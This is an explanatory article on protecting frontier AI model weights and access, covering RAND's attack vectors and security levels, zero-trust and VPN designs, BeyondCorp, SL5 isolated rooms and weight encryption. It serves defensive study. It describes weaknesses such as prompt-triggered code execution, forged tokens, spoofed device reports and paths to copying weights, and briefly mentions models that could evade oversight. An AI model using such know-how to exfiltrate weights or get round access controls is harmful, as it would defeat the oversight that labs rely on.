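# Access control for frontier AI models: weights, internal use and outside users

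## What has to be protected, and who needs access to it?

Access control for frontier AI models means deciding which people, programs and machines may read, run or query the most capable AI systems, and enforcing those decisions with software, hardware and workplace rules. An AI developer (a "lab") has to keep a model on servers that can run it, let its own researchers work with versions that nobody outside has seen, and sell customers access to finished versions. Each of these needs creates a route to the model. Access control aims to prevent anyone from using these routes to copy the model or to reach a model they aren't cleared to use.

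The lab has to protect the files that contain a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, fill terabytes of storage. Running the finished model is called inference: a server loads the weights into its processors' memory, takes in a user's text and computes a reply. Customers normally don't have a copy of the weights. They send text and receive replies through an API (application programming interface). The laptop, workstation or server from which someone requests access is called an endpoint.

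### A stolen file and an abused account

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its case for guarding weights rests largely on cost. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who wants to rebuild such a model also needs the data and the engineering. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which a thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word on average). At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 prices,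 but they would have to change by many orders of magnitude before running a stolen model cost nearly as much as training one.

Once a weight file has been stolen, the lab cannot shut off the thief's copy or see the requests it answers, and the thief can make more copies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, stresses that whoever holds the weights can use the model immediately and can also fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose) without doing any research of their own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published policy on severe risks, adds that they may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company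 Mistral in early 2024.

An abused account is a smaller problem than stolen weights because the abuse happens on the lab's own machines, where the lab can log, filter, slow down or refuse each request. The lab can also close the account, which stops the abuser from getting more answers through it. The abuser keeps the answers already given, however, and with enough of them can train an imitation of the model, a problem that the design of customer access has to address. A lab cannot cut off someone running stolen weights on other machines, so it can reasonably tolerate some risk of account abuse while trying to bring the risk of the weights being copied close to zero.

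### Three kinds of access

RAND looked at five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. For access control, a simpler approach is to sort by whether the user obtains the weights, use of an internal model, or use of a model from outside the lab.

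Machines need to read the weights far more than people do. Servers need them to run inference, and training systems both read and rewrite them. Researchers and engineers often work with the weights, but RAND judges that most of this work does not require free read access to the whole file. A researcher can instead submit a job to a system that reads the weights and returns results. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have more direct access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that tighter interfaces would make the question much less contentious, since fewer people would lose anything if direct access were removed. The main risk from abuse of this access is theft, though someone with write access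 could also tamper with the model.

Internal use involves a wider group. Researchers query unreleased models to study them, and other staff use them for everyday work. AI agents (programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps) also send requests on behalf of staff or other agents. Contractors may need the same models for a particular job. A person who abuses internal use gets the model's abilities, possibly with fewer safeguards than a customer would meet, but not a copy of the model. Google DeepMind, for example, requires its safeguards against misuse for external deployments only, because it judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. For models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, it extends the requirement to "high-risk internal deployments". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal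 coding assistant that can read most of the company's code may show a user material from a project that the user has no permission to see.

Outside use covers paying customers, outside testers who probe a model for dangerous abilities, and off-site contractors. Some models are open to anyone with an account and some only to selected users. The obvious abuse is to ask the model for help with something harmful. The API can also expose more than plain answers. RAND's description of public deployment includes fine-tuning by customers and the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Testers may get access early. Google DeepMind allows itself to skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a low-risk deployment to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the risk.

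These categories are less distinct in practice. An outside user with an on-premises deployment also holds the weights. RAND's list of attacks includes "prompt-triggered code execution", in which text sent to a model causes the software around it to run an attacker's commands. Someone who is only supposed to send questions may then gain access to a machine that can read the weights. A lab therefore has to decide who gets which kind of access and, separately, prevent one kind from turning into another.

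### A researcher who may query a model but not download it

Suppose a researcher is studying how an unreleased model answers medical questions. She logs in with a password and a hardware security key, which the system uses to establish who she is. This step is called authentication. The system then issues a session token, a credential that identifies her until it expires, so she doesn't have to log in again for every question.

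Suppose a user logs in and sends a model a prompt. The service checks whether her role allows her to query that model, a step called authorization. It does, so a server that can read the weights computes the answer and sends her the text. The weights never reach her laptop. Later, she asks the storage system for a copy of the weights. Authentication succeeds again because her login is still valid, but authorization fails because her role doesn't allow her to download them. The system refuses the request and logs the attempt.

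The lab set her permissions according to the rule of least privilege. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as restricting the privileges of users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum that their tasks require. Those processes include AI agents. If the researcher sets an agent to run her questions overnight, it needs permission to query one model and save the answers, and should not get her other permissions. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, applies the same principle to weights and recommends restricting access by role and privilege, encrypting the files, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices.

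Least privilege is hard to maintain. *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that people's needs change during their time with an organisation and that privileges "are given but never revoked". If our researcher needed direct access to weights for a project last year, and nobody has since removed the permission, the afternoon's request succeeds, whether it comes from her or from someone who has taken over her account.

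### RAND's attacks, attackers and security levels

A careful permission list covers only some of the ways in. RAND collected 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

- Running unauthorized code (4 vectors), such as exploiting a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered.
- Compromising existing credentials (4), for instance by tricking an employee or finding an exposed password.
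- Undermining the access control system itself (4), through a bug or backdoor in the software that checks identities and permissions.
- Bypassing the main security system (3), as when a second, less protected copy of the weights exists.
- AI-specific attacks (5), including prompt-triggered code execution and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3), such as wiretaps or reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions.
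- Unauthorized physical access (7), from planted devices to an armed break-in.
- Supply chain attacks (3), through bought equipment, borrowed code or vendors who hold information.
- Human intelligence (5), including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

The researcher's login and permissions mainly help against stolen credentials and do little against a planted device or a forgotten backup. RAND warns that spending more on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker may need only one of them to reach the weights file.

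RAND's list of attack vectors is based on fairly good evidence. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to cases that are not public. The evidence for the scores is weaker. Experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed against an average technology company, and RAND took a rough "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about espionage, physical intrusion and what the strongest states can do.

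RAND defined five attacker classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matched a security level (SL) to each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in 2026.

| Attacker class | Comparable operation, at most | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 likely stops amateur and untargeted attacks |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most moderate-effort professional attacks |
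| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 likely stops criminal groups and disgruntled employees |
| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by state groups |
| OC5: top cyber-capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, with state resources | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

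RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A lab at SL2 may have followed industry practice thoroughly and still have no protection against a dishonest employee, which RAND called one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND also defines the top level, SL5, more cautiously, using "could plausibly be claimed" instead of "likely". In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

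RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of concrete measures it estimated to be the minimum for reaching that level. These lists are informed guesses, since nobody has tested an SL4 system against a set of OC4 operations. Some of RAND's experts believed that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder OC5 operations.

### What has built on the scale since

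Labs have widely adopted the general idea but follow the levels more loosely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, found measures to protect weights in 11 of the 12 company policies published by then. Google DeepMind uses RAND's level numbers and goals but not its lists of measures, so its "security level 3" need not include everything in RAND's SL3 benchmark. It has also added a "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends this level for models that could substantially help with biological or chemical weapons, arguing that the groups who would gain most from such help are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3-level attack to steal the weights. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level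 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

The company may accept a lower level than recommended if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new level but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The objection is fair, because outsiders can see from a numbered level in a company policy what the company is aiming for, but would need an independent audit to establish whether it got there.

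Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that go into building models, and list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Weights are easier to defend than these insights because they are large and a lab can keep them in a few guarded places, while insights can leak in a conversation. There is also now a draft standard for SL5. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third in importance, confidential computing (hardware that shields data while a processor is using it) fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services or tools, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses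 at length.

Applied to the three kinds of access, least privilege gives roughly this allocation:

| User | Read the weights | Use an internal model | Use a model from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference and training servers | Yes | Run it for staff | Run it for customers |
| Researchers | Rarely, through an interface that resists copying | Yes, for their projects | Not needed for the job |
| The lab's AI agents | No | Yes, for the assigned task | Not needed for the task |
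| Customers | No, except in on-premises deployment | No | Yes |
| Outside testers | No | No | Yes, sometimes before release |
| Contractors | No | Only if the job requires it | Only if the job requires it |

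## How do perimeter, VPN and zero-trust designs treat office machines and travelling laptops?

Under that allocation a researcher may query an unreleased model, but the lab still has to decide which machines she may use. An office workstation stays behind a locked door, on cables the lab owns. A laptop goes to homes, conferences and hotels, where other people run the Wi-Fi and cleaning staff can enter the room. Network designs differ mostly in how much they trust a workstation because it is in the office, and in what they require of a laptop because it is outside.

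Suppose the researcher who studies medical answers sends the model one prompt from her desk and another from a hotel. Her role permits both. The design determines what the system checks before each prompt reaches the model, and how useful her stolen password, session token or whole machine would be to a thief.

### The office network as a perimeter

The perimeter model trusts a machine because it is inside the organisation's network. Firewalls at the edge block connections from the internet, while machines inside can reach one another fairly freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication on the main alternative to this design, compares the trusted area to an airport terminal, where passengers and staff mix freely once they have passed the security checkpoint.

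A lab can also check devices at each network socket using IEEE 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to wired and wireless networks. When the researcher plugs in her workstation, the switch passes only login messages, which it relays to an authentication server. The workstation presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the machine's identity to a cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the key. If the server accepts the certificate, the switch opens the port. It can also place the workstation on a VLAN, a section of the network kept separate from the rest. A stranger who plugs a laptop into a meeting-room socket gets no further than the login messages. Simpler schemes recognise a machine by its MAC address, a hardware number that the machine itself reports, but Rose and colleagues warn that attackers can fake these addresses.

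802.1X identifies the machine that has connected, but doesn't check it for malware or monitor what it does afterwards. Someone with a few minutes alone at the desk may be able to insert a small device between the workstation and the wall socket and send traffic through the port the workstation has opened, unless the lab also encrypts the traffic on that cable.

In the morning, the researcher passes a badge reader, a certificate check and her own login at the model service. The service assumes that the other traffic on its part of the network comes from machines and people that belong there. In the evening, the firewall drops her connection from the hotel, because a pure perimeter design protects the model from laptops outside the office by blocking them entirely.

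A thief outside the building can't immediately use an employee's password or session token, because neither gets through the firewall. Either may work from an office machine already infected with malware. A stolen workstation holds whatever files the employee saved on it, and the thief could bring it back and plug it into a live network socket if the lab hasn't yet cancelled its certificate. The larger danger is that an attacker can use one infected machine to explore the others. Rose and colleagues count this "lateral movement" among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies, whose perimeter firewalls do little against an attack that starts inside.

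### A tunnel from the hotel

A virtual private network (VPN) lets the hotel laptop join the office network. The lab runs a gateway at the network's edge, reachable by anyone on the internet. When the laptop's VPN program connects, the gateway checks the researcher's password, usually a second factor such as a hardware key, and in stricter setups a certificate on the laptop. The laptop and the gateway agree on encryption keys, and the gateway gives the laptop an internal network address. From then on, the laptop encrypts its traffic to the lab, the gateway decrypts it, and the model service receives requests that appear to come from inside the network.

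The tunnel stops whoever runs the hotel's Wi-Fi from reading or altering the prompt, though they can still see that the laptop is exchanging data with a gateway. It does much less to secure the laptop itself. In the traditional configuration, the gateway checks the user once and then treats the laptop like a machine in the office, although nobody has guarded it since it left. Malware on the laptop can use the tunnel too. A lab can limit each VPN user to a few services, and many gateways can turn away a laptop that lacks recent patches, but the tunnel works without either restriction.

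If the VPN gateway requires only a password, someone who steals it can join the internal network from anywhere and then try the same password on the model service. Requiring a second factor or a device certificate blocks this route. The researcher logs in to the gateway and the model service separately, so there are two session tokens. Someone who copies the model service's token still needs a way into the network, which the gateway's token may provide. A thief who takes the laptop while it is unlocked and connected gets both tokens and can probe everything else the tunnel reaches. If the laptop is switched off and its disk is encrypted, a thief who doesn't know the password gets little more than the hardware.

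VPNs also work poorly with services hosted outside the office. If the lab rents its email or computing from a cloud company, a VPN may send the hotel laptop's traffic to headquarters first and then back out to the cloud. Rose and colleagues advise against requiring that detour.

### Zero trust and the single request

Zero trust does not trust a device because of its network location, so an office workstation loses its advantage over a travelling laptop. Rose and colleagues trace the idea to a US Defense Department design known as "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 argued against relying on network boundaries. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (Campbell, 2026) dates the name to 2010.

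The NIST design separates the decision from its enforcement. A policy decision point determines whether to allow access. It has two parts: a policy engine, which reaches the verdict, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by setting up or cutting the connection. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and lets through only what the decision point has approved. In one common arrangement, the researcher's evening prompt travels like this:

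1. A small program on her laptop, the agent, picks up the request for the model service and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine looks up her account and permissions, the laptop's record, the rules for this model and any current warnings about attacks.
3. If the engine approves, the administrator sends the agent and the service's gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key.
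4. The agent and the gateway open an encrypted channel and the prompt goes through. The gateway stands directly in front of the model service, which communicates only with the gateway.
5. The administrator closes the channel when the work is finished, when time runs out or when a security alert arrives.

Zero trust applies the same checks to a laptop in the office as to one in a hotel. Rose and colleagues tell remote staff to assume that the local network is hostile, and they tell the organisation to assume that an attacker is already on its own network. Location can still be one factor in an access decision. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, lists it alongside the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether the user is behaving as usual.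 A lab could therefore let a laptop in a hotel read email but not use an unreleased model, or refuse access to the model from any device outside the country.

Some organisations require each request to meet a fixed set of criteria, while others combine the signals into a score and compare it with a threshold for the resource. A simple engine evaluates each request in isolation, while a "contextual" one also compares it with the user's usual behaviour. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who opens 20 to 30 employee records on a normal day and then requests more than 100. Each request is within the officer's permissions, so only a contextual engine would raise an alert. Normal behaviour is much harder to define for a researcher whose daily use of a model varies from ten prompts to ten thousand, and a lab would get either many false alarms or a limit too loose to catch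 much.

Most systems also fall short of checking "each request". NIST defines zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but its principles call for access to be granted per session and allow the requester to have been checked "sometime recently". Between checks, the researcher keeps her access because of a check made minutes or hours earlier. Rose and colleagues want monitoring to continue during the session, with a fresh login when something changes, and they acknowledge a trade-off with usability and cost.

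A thief with only an employee's password should fail if the system also requires a second factor and a recognised device. A stolen session token is more serious. If it is a "bearer" token, which works for whoever presents it, the thief can use it from another machine until it expires. Services can prevent this by tying the token to a key on the employee's laptop. A thief who takes the laptop itself while it is unlocked has the right device and a live session, and can do whatever the employee is allowed to do until somebody reports the theft or the system detects odd behaviour. Zero trust should still stop the thief from moving on to systems outside the employee's permissions. Rose and colleagues accept that an attacker with valid credentials and the organisation's own device may still open what that account can open, and they expect attackers to choose victims for the access they have. At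 a lab, the obvious targets are therefore the people with the broadest model access.

Campbell, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, objects that the NIST publication doesn't mention model files or threats that arise while a model is answering. The objection is limited but correct. Zero-trust controls can determine whether the researcher's prompt reaches the model, but they don't check whether the prompt contains an attack on the software around the model.

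### Google's device inventory

Google has published the most detailed account of a large company making this change, to a system it calls BeyondCorp. The original paper, *BeyondCorp* (2014), reports that Google moved all client devices in its buildings onto an "unprivileged" network that resembled an outside connection. From there a machine could reach the internet, a few basic services such as network name lookup, and the systems that manage its configuration. A strictly managed access list separated this network from the rest of Google's, so plugging in at the office no longer gave a machine access to internal applications. Google kept 802.1X for wired and wireless connections, but used it to assign each device to a suitable network segment.

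Those applications sit behind gateways, including web proxies that take in a request, check it and pass it on. The gateways consult a central access control engine, which relies on an inventory of devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that the inventory drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Some of the data, such as a laptop's patch level and the result of its last security scan, came from observation. IT staff entered the rest, such as the name of the laptop's owner, by hand.

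Google's Trust Inferer program uses this record to assign each device to a trust tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent records across all the data sources. A laptop missing some less important patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. One missing a critical patch may reach only the services that repair it, and a laptop known to be lost or stolen can lose all access. Credentials also expire sooner at higher tiers, so a researcher with access to more sensitive data has to prove her presence more often.

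According to *BeyondCorp* (2020), a Chinese translation of the original paper, Google issues each device its own certificate only if the device has a correct inventory record. It keeps the certificate in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a security chip) or in a protected store run by the operating system. The device uses the certificate in all its communication with company services, but the certificate alone gives no access. The user must also log in with two factors, and the login system then issues short-lived tokens for particular resources. Osborn and colleagues explain that if someone copies a certificate to another machine, the inventory system detects the same certificate on two devices whose other identifying numbers don't match, and lowers the trust assigned to both devices.

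Under a zero-trust design, a researcher has almost the same access from a hotel as from the office. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* says new employees can reach their tools from anywhere if they use their company laptop, and notes that this is slightly simplified. A thief would need the researcher's password and either her laptop or malware on it. If the gateway checks both the token and the device's certificate, a token copied to a machine without that certificate is of little use.

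BeyondCorp depends on accurate device records, which took a great deal of work to produce. Different databases identified the same laptop by different serial numbers, repairs moved parts between machines, and people made typing errors. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they need. Some services were hard to move to the new system and needed exceptions, and Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date to keep the people running the service accountable. The exceptions also made it harder to tell employees why the system had refused them access, so Google trained its support staff and built a tool that analyses how a device was assigned its tier and suggests a remedy. Osborn and colleagues conclude that BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security. They support this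 by reporting that more of the company's devices had current patches, but they were describing their own employer's system and give no figures on break-ins before and after. There is better evidence that BeyondCorp was widely used, since Google stated in 2021 that most of its employees worked through it every day.

### A room instead of a laptop

A lab can also decide that some models are too sensitive for any laptop. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take this position in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level. A lab would develop, train and internally use its most protected models on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to any outside network. Every system with network access to protected information would have to be in a "Red Zone", a hardened room modelled on those where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. "Black Zones"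 could be in the same building but would have no network path to that information.

The room is fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding against radio signals and sound insulation against eavesdroppers. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. All equipment is wired, with its wireless parts removed or disabled, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. That ban addresses the risk of someone photographing the screen with a phone, which none of the other designs addresses. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

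Researchers can send prompts only from fixed terminals inside a Red Zone, which they enter through a mantrap. A laptop in a hotel has no path to the network, so a researcher working from another city needs another Red Zone there. The draft gives a remote office in San Francisco as an example, and it must meet the same standard as the main site. Encrypted links join the sites, with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

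Her password and session token are useless to anyone who can't get into the room. A stolen terminal has no connection once it leaves. What the design takes for granted is the people inside and the equipment they use, which explains why so much of the draft deals with vetting and supply chains. (The systems that read the weights get a further layer of isolation within this network.)

The draft's entry rules would hinder research considerably. Only people with its highest clearance, the level held by custodians of the weights, may enter unescorted, and everyone else needs a continuous escort with that clearance. Applied literally, this would require a weight custodian in the room whenever an ordinary researcher wanted to query a protected model, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's aim of keeping research fast. In 2020, Rose and colleagues judged that allowing access only through a directly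 connected terminal was disproportionately restrictive in most cases. But they had ordinary government work in mind, while Thiergart and colleagues are planning against the strongest attackers on RAND's scale.

The rooms would also need honest inspection. The draft lets the lab's own chief security officer certify them, but leaves open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It expresses hope that labs will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It sets out requirements and reports no results from a working installation.

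### What a healthy device report is worth

Zero trust relies heavily on device posture, the measured state of a machine. A management program on the laptop typically records the operating system version, any missing patches, whether the disk is encrypted and whether the antivirus program is running. A good report rules out many ordinary problems, such as a laptop that missed a critical update because it went unused for a month. Posture data also lets a lab act quickly when a new flaw appears. Google, for example, cut off phones that might be vulnerable to Stagefright, a flaw in Android, before they made an access request.

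A posture check relies on a report from the laptop being checked, so an attacker who fully controls the operating system may be able to make the management program send false results that pass. Google makes this harder by comparing many data sources, some of which, such as network scanners, don't run on the laptop. Even an accurate report describes the laptop at an earlier moment and covers only known problems, so a patched, encrypted laptop can still have malware that exploits an undiscovered flaw. Posture checks also can't show that the researcher is the one typing, or that nobody is looking over her shoulder in the hotel lobby.

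Attestation relies on a security chip instead of the operating system. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next piece before running it and records the fingerprint in the chip. When the laptop requests access, the server sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the recorded fingerprints, using a key designed never to leave the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old response. The server then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

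A valid answer is good evidence that a particular chip is present and that the machine started the listed software. Replacing the operating system with a doctored one would change the fingerprints. But approved software can have flaws, and malware that exploits one after startup may leave every recorded fingerprint intact. The malware could also use the chip to sign its requests without extracting the key. *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that a security measure is "only as secure as the other systems it trusts". Here the lab also has to trust the chip's maker and the people who keep the list of approved software up to date.

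Thiergart and colleagues require attestation from the processors that run protected models, so that a data provider can check a processor's identity and firmware without trusting the computer around it. Their design does not include laptops, so it has no equivalent requirement for them. For a lab that does allow travelling laptops, attestation is useful mainly because it makes a long-lasting, hidden infection harder to achieve, and because a key in a chip is much harder to copy than a key in a file.

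### Administration workstations and remote desktops

One option less drastic than a Red Zone is to give administrators a second machine used only for administration, with no email, no general web browsing and only a short list of approved programs. Most infections start with a message or a web page, so this machine avoids most of them. The people who manage the access system need it most. Rose and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the policy engine's rules can make unapproved changes, and that an attacker who read the rules could learn which accounts are most valuable. They recommend limiting such access to dedicated administrator accounts. A dedicated machine is a useful addition because a separate account gives little protection if its owner types the password into an infected computer.

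A lab could treat the researcher the same way and let her use unreleased models only from a locked-down workstation fixed to a desk. She'd lose her evening session but keep an ordinary laptop for everything else. The arrangement fails if the inconvenience leads her to copy results to the laptop. It also fails if the lab lets her control the workstation from the laptop, because an attacker then needs to infect only the laptop.

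With a remote desktop, a travelling researcher's programs run on a computer in the lab's data centre, while her laptop shows a picture of the screen and sends back her keystrokes and mouse movements. The lab can patch and monitor the desktop centrally, and can turn off copying, printing and file transfer. Her prompt and the model's answer are never saved as files on the laptop, so a thief who takes it after she has logged off finds very little.

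While she's working, though, malware on the laptop can record the screen and her keystrokes. It may also type its own commands when she steps away, and these are hard to tell from hers on the remote desktop. A remote desktop moves much of the trust from the laptop to the data centre, where the lab has more control. It greatly reduces accidental copying and makes a lost laptop much less useful to whoever has it. If an attacker already controls the laptop, it mostly makes their work slower and less convenient. The computers that host the desktops and the gateway in front of them also become targets, because many researchers' sessions pass through them.

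Rose and colleagues describe two variations of this approach. In the first, users reach the sensitive service through a web portal. This requires no added software on the laptop, but the lab can check the laptop's condition only while it is connected, and often only in limited detail. In the second, an approved application runs in a sealed compartment on the laptop, such as a virtual machine, and the enforcement point refuses all other programs. The compartment may protect the application from an infection elsewhere on the laptop, but an attacker who controls the underlying operating system can usually watch or alter what runs inside it.

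### When the gateway is the way in

All these checks work only if the equipment running them is secure. VPN gateways have a poor security record, partly because they have to accept connections from anyone on the internet. In January 2024 the software company Ivanti disclosed two flaws in its VPN gateway, Connect Secure. One let attackers skip authentication and the other let them run commands, so an attacker with no password could use them together to take control of the gateway. Attackers had been exploiting the flaws since at least December 2023, and in some cases they altered the gateway's login page to capture employees' passwords.

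In Emergency Directive 24-01, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies, first ordered those agencies to apply Ivanti's temporary fix. On 31 January it told them to disconnect every affected gateway by the end of 2 February. Before reconnecting a gateway, an agency had to reset it, upgrade it, and replace the certificates, keys and passwords it had held. CISA also told agencies to assume that attackers had compromised the user accounts associated with the gateways. At the end of February, CISA and its partners warned that Ivanti's tool for checking a gateway's integrity had failed to detect intrusions.

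A similar case in September 2025 involved Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances, which combine a firewall with a VPN gateway. CISA's Emergency Directive 25-03 gave agencies about a day to check for intruders and until the end of the month to disconnect models that were losing Cisco's support. On some appliances, the intruders had changed the memory that controls startup, so their access survived restarts and upgrades. Cisco reported finding this only on older models that lacked secure boot, the kind of startup software check that a lab might require on its laptops.

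A zero-trust proxy shares some weaknesses with the VPNs in these cases, which sellers of zero-trust products often cite as a reason to abandon VPNs. It too faces the internet, runs complicated software and controls access to every resource behind it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge much of this. A compromised policy administrator could open resources that the rules would otherwise deny, and an attacker who blocks access to the decision point can halt the organisation's work. The identity provider, the service that logs people in, is just as central. In 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens. The tokens let the group bypass login, including multi-factor checks, and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies.

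Zero trust still has a central point of failure in its proxy. A captured proxy can do more or less damage than a captured VPN gateway, depending on how the lab has built the rest of its systems. A captured gateway puts the intruder on the network, where every internal service with a weak login is exposed. A captured proxy reaches only the services behind it, but if those services accept the proxy's identification of the user without checking it, the intruder can pose as any researcher in the company. A lab can reduce that risk by having the model service itself check a signed statement from the identity provider, and by putting the most sensitive models behind a separate proxy with its own administrators. The systems that store weights shouldn't be reachable through the employees' proxy.

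Zero-trust systems can also fail without an attack. Osborn and colleagues worried that a breakdown of BeyondCorp could lock out the staff who had to repair it, so Google let a very small group of maintainers restore an earlier state of the inventory and change access rules in an emergency. Any lab with such a system needs a similar way back in. Because this emergency route gives access to everything, it should be protected at least as strictly as the normal one.

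Few organisations run only one of these designs. Rose and colleagues expect most to mix zero trust with older perimeters indefinitely. An AI lab has good reason to mix them on purpose, because protecting an unreleased frontier model justifies more inconvenience than protecting a chatbot for office work. The table assumes that each design is working as intended and that the lab has not yet noticed the theft.

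| Design | Morning prompt from the office | Evening prompt from the hotel | Thief has the password | Thief has the session token | Thief has the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with 802.1X | Certificate check at the socket, then her login | No connection | No use from outside; may work from an infected office machine | Same as the password | Saved files, and network access if the certificate still works at a live socket |
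| VPN | As in the perimeter model | Gateway checks her login, ideally with a second factor and a certificate, then admits the laptop to the network | Network access, if the gateway asks for nothing more | The gateway's token may open the network; the service's token needs another way in | If unlocked and connected, her access and a position from which to probe the network |
| Zero trust | Checks on user, device and behaviour | Same checks, with location as one signal | Little, without her second factor and a recognised device | Her access until it expires, unless the service ties it to her device | If unlocked, her access, but no general access to the network |
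| Remote desktop | Login to a desktop in the data centre | Same, through a gateway | Depends on the gateway's other checks | Possibly control of her desktop session | If unlocked, control of the live session; otherwise few or no files |
| Red Zone terminal | Mantrap, clearance or escort, then her login | No connection | Nothing without entry to the room | Nothing without entry to the room | No network access once the terminal leaves the room |

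## How can servers use the weights while no one person can copy them?

An inference server has to read the model's weights for every reply, so a lab can't protect them by keeping the only copy offline. It can still let servers use the weights while preventing any employee acting alone from copying them. To do this, the lab has to control who can use the decryption keys, what code the servers run, and who can change those permissions or that code.

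### From the training cluster to the inference server

Labs publish little about how they move weights between machines. A careful lab that relies on well-established techniques might do it as follows.

Training splits the weights across thousands of processors. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and a late one is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The main control at this stage is signed code. Engineers submit the training program for review, a build system compiles and digitally signs the reviewed version, and the cluster's machines check the signature before running the program. An engineer would therefore need a reviewer to approve any line that sends checkpoints to her own server.

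Before a checkpoint leaves the cluster, the program generates a random data key, encrypts the checkpoint with it, and sends the data key to a key server, which encrypts it under a master key. The program then stores the encrypted checkpoint and the encrypted data key together and erases the unencrypted data key. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts on request but has no function for exporting the key. Storage administrators can copy, move or delete the checkpoint file, but they can't read it.

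If the weights are encrypted, the lab can guard a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of data. The key is easy to keep in one place, but anyone who sees it could write it down and carry it out. If the storage administrators also run the key server, encryption hardly protects the weights from them, so the lab should give the two jobs to different people.

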